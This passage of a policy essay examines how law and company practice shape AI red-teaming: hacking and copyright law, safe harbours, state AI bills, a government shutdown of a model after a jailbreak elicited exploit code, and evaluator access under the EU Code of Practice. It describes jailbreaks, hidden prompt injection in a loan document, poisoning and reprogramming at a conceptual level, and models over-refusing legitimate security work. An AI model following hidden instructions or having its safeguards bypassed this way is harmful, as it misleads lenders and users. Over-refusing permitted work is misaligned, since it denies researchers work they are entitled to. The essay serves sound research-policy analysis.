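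The defence probably matters less to security research than its wording suggests. Most of the act's prohibitions depend on intent, such as the bans on developing a system in order to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A tester who jailbreaks the lender's chat assistant has found a weakness, which the act does not prohibit, so the lender needs no defence for it. The defence also applies only to this act, so a customer can still sue under another law. Court decisions on the defence will probably be slow to come, because the act is less than a year old and many disputes should be settled early through the 60-day period.

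Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI came closer to the problem in the economic model. It required developers to tell the attorney general and the companies using their systems within 90 days of finding, through their own testing, that a deployed system had probably caused discrimination. It paired this duty with an affirmative defence for companies that discovered and cured a violation through adversarial testing or red teaming, among other methods, and that followed NIST's risk management framework or an equivalent. The act covered discrimination, not attacks, but a similar pairing could work for security flaws.

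Companies have had little chance to use the clause. The legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and then appears to have replaced the act with a narrower law before the act applied to anyone. If so, the clause is useful as a design but offers no evidence of how companies or courts would have responded.

An affirmative defence also discourages the habit of leaving findings unwritten, because a company needs records to prove how it discovered the violation. Eichen and colleagues point out that courts don't let a company rely on some privileged material while withholding the rest. The company's lawyer therefore has to decide whether a test report is more useful kept secret or used as a defence, and a generous defence gives more companies a reason to write the report.

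Another approach is to protect reporting. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides that a company does not lose privilege by reporting an incident to the federal government. Schwarcz and colleagues would go further by protecting the confidentiality of breach investigations whether or not a lawyer runs them, while obliging companies to disclose specified technical evidence. Companies could then write honest reports without putting a lawyer between the investigators and the people who have to fix the system. The disclosure duty is needed because victims would lose some documents that they now use in court.

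The EU's Code of Practice for the most capable models offers a milder reassurance. One recital, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". It adds that the information behind an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company notices, so companies should record relevant information before anything goes wrong. Breach lawyers tend to advise the opposite. Another recital states that the AI Office will treat what it receives as confidential.

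The voluntary code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing covers only serious incidents, not weaknesses that a red team finds before anyone exploits them. Even a report that admits no wrongdoing can contain facts that help to prove it, and the code cannot bind national courts on how to weigh those facts. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models only since August 2026, so companies have had little time to learn whether it treats those that report early more leniently than those it catches.

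## The legal risk of attacking a system without permission

A flaw that a company never looks for, or never writes down, may stay hidden unless an independent researcher finds it. Suppose a doctoral student suspects that hidden text in a bank statement can steer the software that a lender uses to read documents. The student could apply for a loan with honest figures, hide a harmless instruction in the statement and see whether the software follows it. But the lender hasn't agreed to the test, and the student can't easily find out whether it is legal.

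Most of this uncertainty predates AI regulation and comes from hacking laws of the 1980s and 1990s, a 1998 US copyright law, and the terms users accept when they open an account. The new duties on AI developers create no offences for researchers but may affect them indirectly, because a developer that must guard against dangerous uses has a reason to refuse requests that look like attacks.

### Hacking law in the United States

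Two provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, matter most here. One forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The other forbids knowingly sending code or commands to damage a computer. Courts apply both to almost any machine connected to the internet. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and victims who suffer a loss can sue.

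In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) examined the legal risks of eight kinds of attack. They imagined a paid image-recognition service whose terms, like Google's, banned reverse engineering, disrupting the service and building databases from its answers. The attacker was a legitimate user who could see only the answers.

Federal appeals courts disagreed at the time about what "exceeds authorized access" meant. Three, including those for New York and California, required the user to get past a technical barrier. Four others also counted using the access for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking an agreement or policy.

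| Attack | Illegal access, narrow reading | Illegal access, broad reading | Illegal damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Model inversion (reconstructing sensitive training data) | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | No | Possible | No |
| Model extraction | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming (making a model do a different job) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
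| Tampering with a model before others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting bugs in the software that runs the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Evasion was safe on every reading, but reprogramming was not. A misleading image broke none of the assumed terms and damaged nothing. Their example of reprogramming was a set of inputs that made an image classifier count squares, and they reasoned that this impaired the integrity of the system. The distinction is thin, since both attacks send unusual inputs to a trained model and leave it unchanged.

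This distinction matters more now than in 2020, because a jailbreak could fall on either side. Text that gets the lender's chat assistant to explain how to forge a payslip misleads the model, as evasion does, but it also makes the model do something its developer prohibited. Many chatbot providers now forbid users to bypass safeguards, so a jailbreak breaches their terms even where the evasion attack of 2020 did not.

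The Supreme Court settled most of the disagreement about access in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. A Georgia police officer had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money. The court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reason. This is close to the narrow reading, which Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted, and it removes much of the risk in the table's third column. But the court left open whether a contract, and not only a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits, and it did not address the provision on damage.

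The student's legal position therefore depends on what the hidden instruction does. If it makes the document reader add a harmless phrase to its summary, the student has obtained only information that applicants may see. If it makes the reader reveal another applicant's payslip, the student has accessed information that is off limits to all applicants, and *Van Buren* offers little protection.

Siva Kumar and colleagues thought a narrow reading would also improve security. They argued that criminals ignore terms of service, while researchers read them and may give up, so broad terms can amount to security theatre. They also expected companies to build better technical defences if they could no longer rely on their terms. The claim about who obeys the terms is plausible, but the prediction about defences is hard to check, because chatbots spread soon after the ruling and gave companies much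 stronger reasons to build them.

In May 2022 the Justice Department reduced the criminal risk further by telling federal prosecutors to decline cases about good-faith security research. The policy covers testing done solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. It does not stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting under their own hacking laws. Disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection of security researchers, points out in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) that the policy expressly creates no right a researcher could enforce in court.

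The policy also fits AI badly. A document reader that leaks payslips clearly has a security flaw, but it is less obvious that a chatbot that explains forgery has one. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). In comments to the White House science office, HackerOne (2025) wrote that no government action had yet protected broader research on AI trustworthiness. HackerOne earns money from outside testing and would benefit from wider protection, but the policy's text supports the company's point.

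### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice, and one of them covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another for "trustworthiness" research on AI, such as tests for biased or sexually explicit output. The Justice Department and members of Congress supported legal protection for such work, but the Copyright Office recommended against the exemption and the Librarian followed its advice.

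The reasons, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), were better for researchers than the result. The petitioners had named three barriers to their work, and the office decided that getting around them in the ways described was not circumvention:

- **Accounts.** A researcher who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with valid credentials, and most district courts have held that this is not circumvention. Breaking the login system would be different.
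- **Rate limits**, which cap how fast a user can send requests. Waiting longer between requests is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it. Switching internet addresses did not seem to count either, although the office had little evidence on this.
- **Safeguards against harmful output.** These do not lock anything, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through them. A jailbreak prompt may defeat a safeguard's purpose, but the system processes it like any other prompt.

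The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, whose Hacking Policy Council had asked for this clarification, advised that researchers threatened with a lawsuit under section 1201 may now have grounds to call the threat baseless. They still have no exemption, and a court could read the statute differently. Breaking encryption to test an AI system for bias would probably still violate section 1201, because the existing exemption covers only security research.

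A Copyright Office official told IPWatchdog that the research was outside the section's scope and that the refusal was not a comment on the policy behind it (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the head of the office thought lawmakers or another agency might be better placed to act.

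The U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October 2026, in *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which it will examine afresh. The security research exemption should therefore last until October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December to submit their first evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due a month later. After the 2024 decision, anyone seeking an exemption for AI research would need to identify a technical lock that researchers have to break.

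### Account bans and the evidence of deterrence

The Copyright Office concluded that the real obstacle to this research was developers' control of their own platforms. A developer can close a researcher's account without going to court. It can also sue for breach of contract, as the hiQ case showed. hiQ, a data company, had collected public profiles from LinkedIn. LinkedIn's hacking-law argument failed at a preliminary stage in 2022, but later that year a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

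In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) collected the complaints about suspensions. They reported that lost subscriptions could quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that some companies blocked a banned researcher's credit card and email address. They asked developers for a two-part safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research within stated limits. The legal part would rule out lawsuits against researchers who followed the company's published rules for testing and reporting. The technical part would protect accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for researchers or by giving suspended users a proper appeal. They argued that a legal promise alone would not be enough, because a researcher with no account can't do the research.

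More than 350 people signed an open letter in support, a number the Hacking Policy Council (2024) cited as a sign that legal uncertainty was probably deterring researchers. The Copyright Office wanted evidence of research that had not happened, and found little in the examples it received. In one, researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main study of jailbreaks, partly because repeated failed attempts got their accounts suspended. They ran only a small experiment on Ernie but tested OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots without trouble. In the other, Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images, but the artist opened two more accounts and finished the project.

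These examples show researchers paying extra or narrowing their work, but not abandoning whole projects. They are also a biased sample because they come from published papers, and an abandoned project produces no paper. Surveys of ordinary security research provide somewhat better evidence. In a 2016 survey for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. The survey measured reluctance to report flaws, not how much research stopped, and it predates both *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's policy. No one appears to have published a comparable figure for adversarial machine learning.

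The field has grown, so the law probably hasn't stopped much research outright. More likely, it has changed which systems researchers choose. Longpre and colleagues observed that independent testing concentrated on Meta's open models, which anyone can download and attack without fear of losing an account. This research is still useful because attacks on open models often work on closed ones too. But closed products also have filters and monitoring that users can't inspect, and outsiders have tested those less.

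### Defences for researchers in Britain and the EU

In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime even if the motive is to improve security. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities.

Some EU countries already protect security researchers by law. Since 2023, Belgian law has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's consent if they do no more than necessary, have no intent to harm, and promptly notify both the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not publish their findings without the centre's agreement. Portugal added a defence to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Researchers there must also report at once, may not seek any gain beyond their normal pay, and, within ten days of the fix, must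 delete the data they obtained. The German justice ministry proposed a similar change in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed within days and parliament did not pass it before the next election.

All these defences assume that someone enters a computer system, finds a security hole and tells the owner. The student with the bank statement fits this case well, especially if the test exposes other applicants' data. A poisoning experiment on a live system fits badly because it alters data, which the Portuguese rules forbid. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account may not need these defences, since this is hardly unauthorised access, and the defences don't prevent the provider from closing the account.

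The Belgian restriction on publishing could be a serious problem for academics, who may have to wait for an official's agreement before they publish their work. The delay matters less for a flaw in one company's server, which is mainly that company's business once repaired, than for a new way of hiding text from every available detector, which is a scientific finding that other lenders need.

### Promises from companies

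Because hacking law depends so much on authorisation, a company can remove most of a tester's legal risk by agreeing to the test in advance. In January 2026, HackerOne published standard wording for this, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which it describes as giving researchers clear authorisation as well as legal protection (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if a third party makes a claim against them over authorised research.

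According to Johnson, who covers cybersecurity for the news site CyberScoop, the framework extends to AI safety and other unintended behaviour that can affect security, so it could help a researcher whose finding is not a conventional vulnerability. But it is voluntary, and it does not help researchers who test a company that has not signed up. Johnson's report on the launch names no adopters.

It does describe how the leading developers handled outside testers at the time. OpenAI selected and commissioned a network of red teamers, some for as little as five to ten hours a year, and took applications for a separate research access programme. Anthropic's disclosure policy limited testers to the steps "minimally required" to prove a vulnerability existed. Anthropic also told them not to reveal the vulnerability to anyone else without notice from the company, but said it wanted only to coordinate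 the timing.

A minimal-proof rule makes sense for an ordinary software bug, where one working example is enough and every further attempt risks harm. It suits robustness research much less well, because estimating an attack success rate requires many attempts. A tester who stopped at the first success would learn that the system can fail, but not how often or whether a new defence helps.

### Do AI laws make developers refuse researchers?

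Disclose.io examined ten frontier-AI bills in seven US states. Four have become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten makes researchers liable, but they also lack a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model. Disclose.io is concerned for researchers who use these models as tools, for instance to sort the results of a scan of a client's network.

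That includes a growing share of adversarial machine learning. The strongest automated attacks on language models now come from other language models, as in Google DeepMind's experiments with swarms of agents. If a frontier model refuses to write hidden instructions for the student's bank statement, the student has to use a weaker one. In those experiments, weaker attacking models never broke the most robust Gemini model.

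The bills differ in how clearly they separate authorised testing from cyberattacks. A Michigan bill requires developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". This wording does not distinguish a criminal from a tester hired by the system's owner. California's law and most of the other bills refer to a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This excludes a test that a person directs, but perhaps not an agent that runs an authorised scan on its own. Only Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation.

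Disclose.io accepts that these laws concern catastrophes, which no authorised test comes close to causing, but argues that compliance can still hinder such tests. A developer has to assess capabilities that could in theory lead to a catastrophe and put safeguards on them. A filter that checks one ambiguous request at a time can't determine how much damage will follow or whether the system's owner has agreed, so the easiest way to reduce risk is to refuse.

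Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and it concedes that the laboratories refused offensive cybersecurity requests before anyone drafted these bills. In its view, the laws give an existing filter a legal justification and bring it to the board's attention. If that had a large effect, developers under the same law should have become similarly strict, but they had not by June 2026, six months after California's law took effect. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 would do security work that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 refused. The law covers both companies, so the difference must come mostly from their own choices about each model.

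This is one expert's account, and each company might still have been slightly more permissive without the law. A proper test would send the same authorised security requests to models from before and after a law took effect, and to models from developers above and below its revenue threshold. Comparing models from before and after New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027 will be less informative than it seems, because the largest developers already have to comply with California's.

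The fixes would take little effort, even if their effect is small. Disclose.io wants other states to copy Connecticut's definition and add a sentence saying that the law does not require developers to restrict good-faith research on systems that a user has permission to test. The sentence would not change developers' legal duties, but their lawyers could cite it if an auditor asked why a filter allows such requests. Disclose.io also asks developers to publish what a researcher must do to count as "vetted", so that people without the backing of a university or employer can qualify. The EU's Code of Practice restricts retaliation against good-faith testers, but it does not address this problem because a filter's refusal is not retaliation.

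### The export directive of June 2026

Direct government pressure has had a more visible effect than the state laws. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

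Stamos organised an open letter from security leaders against the order. He saw nothing wrong with Amazon's testing, which he thought was probably part of its normal work as the host, and argued that other public models could do the same things. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but Stamos had independently reached a similar view.

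In late June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in the words of a letter seen by Bloomberg News and quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users got the model back the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Legitimate security researchers therefore lost access to the model for over two weeks, and when it returned it was more likely to refuse their requests. The original testers were not unauthorized outsiders, but the order is still a warning to anyone who reports a bypass, because a finding of modest severity led to all users losing access to the product.

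Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale based on how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would score low on added capability. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, which gave outside researchers an official way to report the kind of finding that had triggered the shutdown.

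## Duties to admit outside testers and receive flaw reports

Anthropic opened its reporting programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks voluntarily, after the shutdown, but a law can require an organisation to accept reports from outsiders or let them test its systems. Outsiders then do the research, so it takes less of the organisation's own specialists' time and doesn't depend on its willingness to look for its own flaws. Governments have imposed such duties on ordinary software and devices for several years, so some data are available.

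### Federal agencies in the United States

In September 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, a statement of how outsiders may test a system and report its flaws. Most agencies had no formal way to receive such reports. Each agency had to promise in its policy not to pursue legal action against anyone who tried in good faith to follow it, and had to extend the policy to all its systems on the internet within two years. Agencies could not restrict testing to vetted people or US citizens. They could ask a finder to delay publication, but only for a reasonable, limited time.

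In *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together (Officially)* (2020), CISA also promised agencies a shared platform for handling the reports, which it launched in July 2021. The table combines figures from CISA's *VDP Platform 2022 Annual Report Showcases Platform’s Success*, SC Media's *CISA*, Cybersecurity Dive (2024) and Bugcrowd's *CISA’s VDP platform annual report explained*.

| Period | Reports received | Valid flaws | Flaws fixed |
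|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | 4,091 | 1,330 | About 85% of the valid ones |
| 2023 | More than 7,000 | 1,094 | 872 |

Agencies fixed 78% more flaws in 2023 than in 2022. The share of reports that were valid fell from about a third to about 15%, although the two totals may not count duplicates in the same way. If an analyst needed half an hour to dismiss each invalid report, those from 2023 would have taken about 3,000 hours, or less than two person-years across more than 50 agencies, which is a small amount of work in return for 1,094 real flaws.

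It is harder to say how many of these reports the directive caused. Bugcrowd, which runs the platform, says participating agencies received on average 155 more reports than others. Some of that difference may arise because larger agencies with more websites were likelier to join, and Bugcrowd has an interest in the result because it sells this kind of service. Still, it seems unlikely that thousands of strangers would have tested government systems without permission and then reported what they found.

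Most of this work probably isn't research in the sense used here. A report that one agency's login page has a well-known weakness helps that agency but teaches nobody else anything. The figures show that many people will test systems once they have permission and an address for reports, but not how many of them discover something new.

### Connected devices in the United Kingdom

British law puts a similar duty on private companies. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers of internet-connected consumer devices sold in the UK, such as cameras, televisions and smart toys, have had to publish a contact for reporting security flaws. They must also say when people who report a flaw can expect an acknowledgement and updates.

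Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, checked the websites of 491 manufacturers worldwide, continuing an annual survey that began in 2018. The share with a channel for reporting flaws rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 27.1% in 2022, about 4 percentage points a year. It fell to 24.0% in 2023, when the researchers greatly enlarged their sample. It rose to 35.6% in the first survey after the law took effect, then by about 5 points to 40.5% in 2025.

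This looks like one large jump in the year of the law, followed by a return to the old pace. Some of the new policies mention the law by name, which supports that reading. But the average rise between 2022 and 2024 was still only about 4 points a year, so part of the jump may come from the change in the sample.

The researchers also looked at the manufacturers of popular devices in large shops. Between 2024 and 2025, the share with a reporting channel rose from 73% to 86% in British shops, from 61% to 77% in shops elsewhere in Europe, and from 45% to 78% in American ones. The United States had the biggest rise despite having no equivalent law, which may be because international brands wrote policies for the British market. The two years are hard to compare because the researchers changed how many manufacturers they sampled from each shop. At Walmart, for example, the number fell from 29 to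 15.

The quality of the channels is uneven. Only 28% of manufacturers had both a policy and the timelines that British law requires. Many companies that had recently adopted a policy did not put it in either of the two standard places where researchers look, and some had filed it under legal compliance. The address printed in Tefal's product manuals led to an error page. The security contact file of Life360, which makes Tile trackers, had expired almost three years earlier. Six manufacturers' policies explicitly ruled out publication. Nobody has counted the reports that came in through these channels, so the survey can show that a company has a channel but not whether anyone reads the reports.

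An organisation with a reporting channel may still treat a finder badly. In 2018 a researcher noticed that City of York Council's recycling app exposed other users' personal data, and reported it through the council's advertised programme. The council announced a data breach by "deliberate and unauthorised access" and went to the police, who concluded that the researcher had not broken the Computer Misuse Act. The American directive guards against this by requiring a promise about legal action, but the British device law does not require one.

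### Reports that go to the government

A duty to report can also keep knowledge of flaws from the public. In July 2021 three Chinese government bodies published rules on software flaws, which took effect that September. Organisations doing business in China must alert the government within 48 hours of discovering a flaw, according to Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* (2023). The rules also forbid sharing unpublished details with foreigners other than the product's maker.

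An early case showed researchers that reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it may not be enough. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a huge number of programs, and told its volunteer maintainers. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

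The effect on public disclosure is less clear than the case suggests. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), published a year after the rules took effect, looked for changes in the flaws that researchers disclosed to large software companies. It presents findings for Microsoft and Red Hat, and its appendix contains charts that show no effect. One year is a short period, and anonymous reports would be hard to trace to China.

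The evidence about where the reports go is stronger. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced how the ministry shares the reports and concluded that the flaws reach bodies working with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, though that inference rests largely on timing. American agencies also sometimes keep flaws for their own use, but Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* notes that the US process for deciding whether to disclose them generally favours disclosure.

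In adversarial machine learning, such rules would hold back findings that other developers need, as the Belgian limit on publishing could.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's first months

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report to the authorities, but only about severe incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report, normally within 14 days of a fix. The duty covers products already on the market, including those a company no longer sells. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

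In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, 56 security experts, by EFF's count, signed an open letter objecting to it, which R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) reproduces. They warned that dozens of government agencies would hold a live list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence services could use and criminals could steal. They also expected a chilling effect on research, because if every report set off a wave of notifications, manufacturers might become less willing to receive reports and researchers less willing to send them.

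Lawmakers accepted some of this. Under a recital reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 68*, flaws found through good-faith testing "should not be subject to mandatory notification". In exceptional circumstances, for instance at the manufacturer's request, an authority may also delay passing a notification to its counterparts in other countries, under rules the European Commission has since set out. But the final law still requires manufacturers to report before a patch exists. The letter had also asked for a ban on using reported flaws for spying or attacks, and HackerOne (2025) was still asking for one two years later.

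Suppose the lender buys its document reader from a software company. If the student hides a harmless instruction in a bank statement and tells the company, the company has no duty to notify anyone. If a fraud ring is using the same trick to get loans, the company probably has 24 hours to send a warning. The two cases may be hard to tell apart in practice, because a company that sees a strange bank statement may not know who sent it. *CRA Reporting Obligations*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, advises companies to report when in doubt.

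It is too early to know whether the experts were right. Jones, an adviser at the security vendor Tanium, says in the comment piece *Cyber resilience reporting* that the September deadline "passed quietly" and that the engineers who write the 24-hour notice are often the ones trying to fix the flaw. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the platform that receives the notices. The platform's first release did not accept voluntary reports, according to Markovic (2026) in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes a November upgrade but does not give the number of notifications.

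The duties take effect in an unfortunate order for researchers. The act will require manufacturers to have a policy for handling flaws reported by outsiders only from December 2027, 15 months after they had to start reporting to governments. Until then, manufacturers have a legal reason to build internal systems for reporting to authorities, but no equivalent reason under this act to build a good channel for researchers. Boards may not notice the difference. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn’t stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, who runs a compliance company, says boards concentrate on the product label required in 2027.

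### Access under the EU's Code of Practice

A reporting channel is enough for researchers who can buy a smart camera and take it apart. But a closed AI model runs on its developer's computers, so outsiders can examine only what the developer allows. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI therefore goes further than requiring a disclosure policy.

After releasing a model, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate access, free of charge, to three things:

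- the most capable version on the market, judged by the risk in question
- that version's chains of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that the developer trained to be helpful but not to refuse, along with its chains of thought

The version with few safeguards is especially valuable for research on defences. When Anthropic tested its classifiers, it judged a jailbreak by comparing the detail in the answers it produced with the detail in an unprotected model's answers. Outsiders who can reach only the protected model can't make that comparison, so they may conclude that a defence works when the model didn't know the answer, or that a jailbreak is dangerous when it produces confident but wrong answers.

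Signatories also may not train their models on evaluators' inputs or the resulting outputs without permission. Otherwise, a company could tune its model to one evaluator's attacks.

The Code also forbids legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. This covers both of the dangers that Longpre and colleagues described, lawsuits and closed accounts. In return, evaluators must not:

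- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- intentionally misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law
- intentionally use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public
- use their findings to threaten anyone

They must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days, or six weeks, after the company learns of the findings. The time to fix an ordinary software flaw is often between 30 and 90 days, according to Panesar and colleagues, so the Code's limit is fairly short. It is much better for academics than the Belgian rule, which requires an official's agreement to publish.

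A company can delay publication for longer if that is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publishing would materially increase a systemic risk. A universal jailbreak that extracts instructions for a biological weapon would fit that description, so the most useful findings may be delayed the longest. The Code does not specify who decides whether a delay is justified, though the company will presumably decide first.

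Companies also don't have to give outside evaluators access to a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than another with regard to the same risk, which roughly means it is no more dangerous than a model already judged acceptable. The exemption saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates. But a small update can weaken a safeguard without changing the model's capabilities, and outsiders would be well placed to notice. How many such weaknesses go unnoticed because of the exemption will depend on whether companies compare the two models' safeguards as carefully as their capabilities.

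The access terms also apply only to systemic risks. CSET (2025) lists the four that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, and harmful manipulation. A hidden instruction that gets someone a loan is none of these, so the student would have little claim to access under the Code. Its ban on retaliation would cover them only if the company had accepted them as an evaluator. Companies choose their own evaluators, using criteria they must publish.

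### Who signed, and what has come of it

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The access terms bind only the few providers with the most advanced models, so they apply less widely than the list suggests. Meta's refusal to sign does little to limit testing of its open models, which anyone can download and test.

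The Commission's list names signatories but not evaluators. The access terms oblige companies to publish their selection criteria, but not the names of the people they select or the number of applications they reject. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how many evaluators have used the terms, or how many would be an "adequate number". A reader of a published evaluation would also need to know whether the evaluator got access because of the Code. The AI Security Institute's February 2026 work on jailbreaks doesn't show that the Code led to access, because the institute was already testing companies' models by agreement.

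The Commission could answer most of these questions without revealing any vulnerabilities by publishing an annual table of the number of evaluators per model, the kinds of access they had, and the number of delays beyond 30 business days.

### Secret tests and embedded evaluators

The United States has no equivalent duty to admit outside testers. The table compares the Code with three arrangements from the second half of 2026. The White House details come from Semafor, and the rest come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

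| Arrangement | Who tests | What they can test | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators who meet a company's published criteria | Released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards | The evaluator, after a delay of up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |
| White House framework, August 2026 | The US government | The strongest models, 30 days before release | The government, which does not plan to publish the details |
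| Anthropic, October 2026 | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | Much of what an employee could see | METR, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | Whatever OpenAI and each organisation agree | Each organisation, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The White House framework covers the cybersecurity risks of new models. The government discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic and is asking developers to submit models, but has kept the tests secret. Critics compare this unfavourably with drug approval and car safety, where the methods are public. Semafor's commentary defends the secrecy, arguing that the science is too young to have produced much worth hiding and that the real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which could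 be useful for cyberattacks as well as defence.

The defence is partly right, because a published list of test prompts would give developers a target to train against, as has happened with fixed attack suites. But the government could keep the prompts secret and still publish how it scores them, how long its testers work and what they know about the safeguards. Without that information, researchers can't tell whether a model passed because it was robust or because the test was weak, and they can't improve the test. Even without it, the public would benefit if a developer fixed a flaw that government testers found.

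A head start for government testers also raises the same concern as the 2023 letter about the Cyber Resilience Act. Testers who find a way around a model's safeguards, or use the model to find flaws in other software, have an incentive to keep quiet if an intelligence service wants the result. The comparison with China is limited, because the White House is asking a few companies for models and has not ordered everyone to report flaws.

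Anthropic's arrangement gives outsiders deeper access than the Code requires. Anthropic likens the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise, and it cannot veto their reports. People with access close to an employee's may be able to see how the company ran its own tests, including attacks that succeeded, and so check whether a low reported attack success rate came from a strong defence or a weak attack. But only six people from one organisation have this access. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

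OpenAI admitted more organisations but set a scope for each. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive people, and Goodfire for studying models' internal workings. This work overlaps only partly with research on deliberate attacks by outsiders, so the arrangement may reveal more about how models behave than about how well their safeguards resist attack.

Both companies can end or narrow these arrangements when they expire, which gives the evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with them. The Code provides weaker access, but that access is harder to withdraw because the AI Act still binds a signatory that leaves the Code.

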